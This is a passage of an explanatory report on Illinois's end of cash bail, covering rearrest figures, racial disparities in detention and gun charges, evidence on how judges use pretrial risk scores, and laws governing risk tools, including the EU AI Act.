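Reported crime in Illinois fell by 11% between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, but crime was also falling nationwide. David Olson of Loyola said the center was not crediting the law with the decline and could not rule out that crime would have fallen further without it, as Capitol Fax (2024) reported.

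Evidence about people on release is more relevant, but the two sides use different measures. *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026), by the Coalition to End Money Bond, which campaigned for the law, reports that 94% of the more than 177,000 people released in Cook County have not been charged with a new offense against a person. The other 6% would be more than 10,000 people. The measure leaves out new charges for offenses such as theft and drug possession, and it cannot show whether the law made a difference without the same figure for the years of cash bail.

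Tabor and Kapoor (2026), in *Three things to know three years later*, say that after cash bail ended, more defendants were released than similar defendants before, and more were charged while on release. They work for Illinois Policy, a think tank that wants to make detention easier. The two findings are connected because people in jail have little chance to be charged with a new crime outside. In the law's first year, 15% of felony offenses in Cook County led to detention, down from 23% the year before, according to Illinois Policy's *SAFE-T Act Year 1*. If 17% of released people are charged again, releasing 850 of every 1,000 defendants instead of 770 would raise the number charged from 131 to about 145, even if nobody became more likely to offend.

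Those 14 additional charges would still matter to the victims. A full comparison would weigh them against the harm of holding 80 more people in jail, most of whom would not have been charged again. It would also have to include what happened to people after their cases ended, to capture the later effects of detention.

### Racial disparities and gun charges

In spring 2025, the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice sent more than 50 volunteers to watch 167 detention hearings at Cook County's main criminal courthouse. Of the people prosecutors wanted to detain, 96% were Black or Latino. Judges granted 74% of the petitions the volunteers saw. Miller (2026) notes in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* that the rate in prosecutors' own data was about two thirds for the same two months and 64% for the whole year.

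The 96% figure does not show where the disparity arose. Police may have arrested mostly Black and Latino people for eligible offenses, or prosecutors may have filed petitions against them more readily than against white people facing the same charges. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know the race of everyone arrested on an eligible charge, including people prosecutors did not seek to detain.

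A detention rule based on charges can carry forward unequal policing even without a risk score, as in gun possession cases. Nearly four in five people arrested for gun possession in Chicago from 2021 to March 2026 were Black, according to The Chicago Reporter. Some of these arrests follow traffic stops, which disproportionately involve Black drivers. Cook County's chief prosecutor took office in December 2024. In 2025, her office sought detention in more than half of cases with common gun-possession charges, more than double the rate in her predecessor's last year.

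Suppose 500 people carry guns illegally in each of two neighborhoods, and police find 60 of them in one and 20 in the other. If prosecutors seek detention in half the cases and judges grant 64% of the petitions, about 19 people from the first neighborhood and 6 from the second will go to jail. The prosecutors and judges would have applied the same standard to everyone they saw, so a check of their decisions alone would find no disparity.

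Since the law took effect, pretrial detention of Black men aged 18 to 40 charged with gun possession in Chicago has risen by 60%. The new prosecutor's policy may explain part of this increase, and it is hard to say how the racial gap changed without a matching figure for white men. Black arrestees in Cook County also stay in jail longer, averaging more than 70 days compared with 47 for white arrestees. These averages do not adjust for the seriousness of the charge.

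Better evidence should already exist, because Illinois requires courts, police, jails and prosecutors to send pretrial data to the state courts' administrative office. The required data include defendants' risk scores, according to the existing list reprinted in a 2026 bill in the Illinois General Assembly. But the Coalition to End Money Bond says the responsible agencies have not published the reports the law requires, and two organizations have sued to obtain the data.

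### How judges respond to scores

A risk score affects defendants only through the people who use it, even if it satisfies a fairness constraint. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but release increased only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Judges in mostly white rural counties changed more than judges in racially mixed ones, so white defendants benefited more across the state. After accounting for regional trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

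A gap can therefore appear even if every judge treats the races alike. Suppose a state has two counties, and judges in each release 60% of low-risk defendants. Of those low-risk defendants, 80% of the white defendants live in the first county and 80% of the Black defendants live in the second. A new score then leads judges to release 80% of low-risk defendants in the first county and 65% in the second. Statewide, the release rate rises to 77% for low-risk white defendants and 68% for low-risk Black defendants. A similar gap could arise in Illinois, where Griffin found that prosecutors sought detention in 15% of eligible cases in one county and 95% in another.

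Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received risk scores but did not have to follow them. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that recidivism fell. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, whose scores were high largely because of their age. Many judges consider young people less blameworthy, which is reasonable at sentencing but conflicts with a score that counts youth as a risk.

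This kind of discretion can undo a fairness constraint. Suppose an analyst adjusts a tool so that two groups have the same average score, but high scores come mostly from youth in one group and from prior convictions in the other. If judges disregard youth but give weight to convictions, they will make harsher decisions about the second group. The published scores would still pass a fairness test, so an analyst would have to test the judges' decisions to find the difference.

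Judges may also apply the same score differently by race. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports that judges in New York City often depart from the recommendations of a pretrial assessment, and not consistently across races. It also describes a 2017 Massachusetts reform that required judges to consider what a defendant could afford when setting bail. The percentage of white people held before trial fell by 40%, while the percentage of Black people held fell by only 3.1%. A rule about how judges respond to risk can therefore also have unequal effects, even if its wording is the same for everyone.

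### Rules and recommendations elsewhere

The 2019 Idaho bill on equal error rates would have tested only a tool's output, not the arrest records behind it.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes further. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It allows systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. Other tools that police or prison authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending count as high risk. Their developers must examine the training data for biases, especially where a system's output influences its future data, the feedback problem that Laufer modeled. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

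American advisory bodies have mostly offered guidance on choosing and using tools. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies a step-by-step framework to three hypothetical cases: software that drafts police reports, general-purpose AI for public defenders, and tools that classify state prisoners. Under the framework, agencies should consider the people affected, the data a tool uses and their own capacity to oversee it. In Canada, the Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) set out the commission's final recommendations in October.

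| Rule or proposal | Data and practices behind the score | The score's output | What officials may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho bill, 2019 | No requirement | Equal error rates | No requirement |
| Illinois detention rules | No requirement | No requirement | Limits detention by charge and evidence, and bars a score as the sole basis |
| Illinois provision on a statewide tool | No requirement | The court must consider a tool that does not discriminate | For use in setting release conditions |
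| EU rules for high-risk systems | Developers must examine training data for bias | Accuracy requirements | Human oversight |
| Mayson's proposals | Stop predicting outcomes that the records distort, and investigate the enforcement behind them | Same score for the same risk, whatever the person's race | Support by default, detention for acute threats |

The EU's data duty comes closest to addressing label bias in law, but a developer can examine only the data it has, which omits offenses that police missed. Even if other evidence showed that officers were searching one neighborhood's drivers more often, only the police could change how they search.
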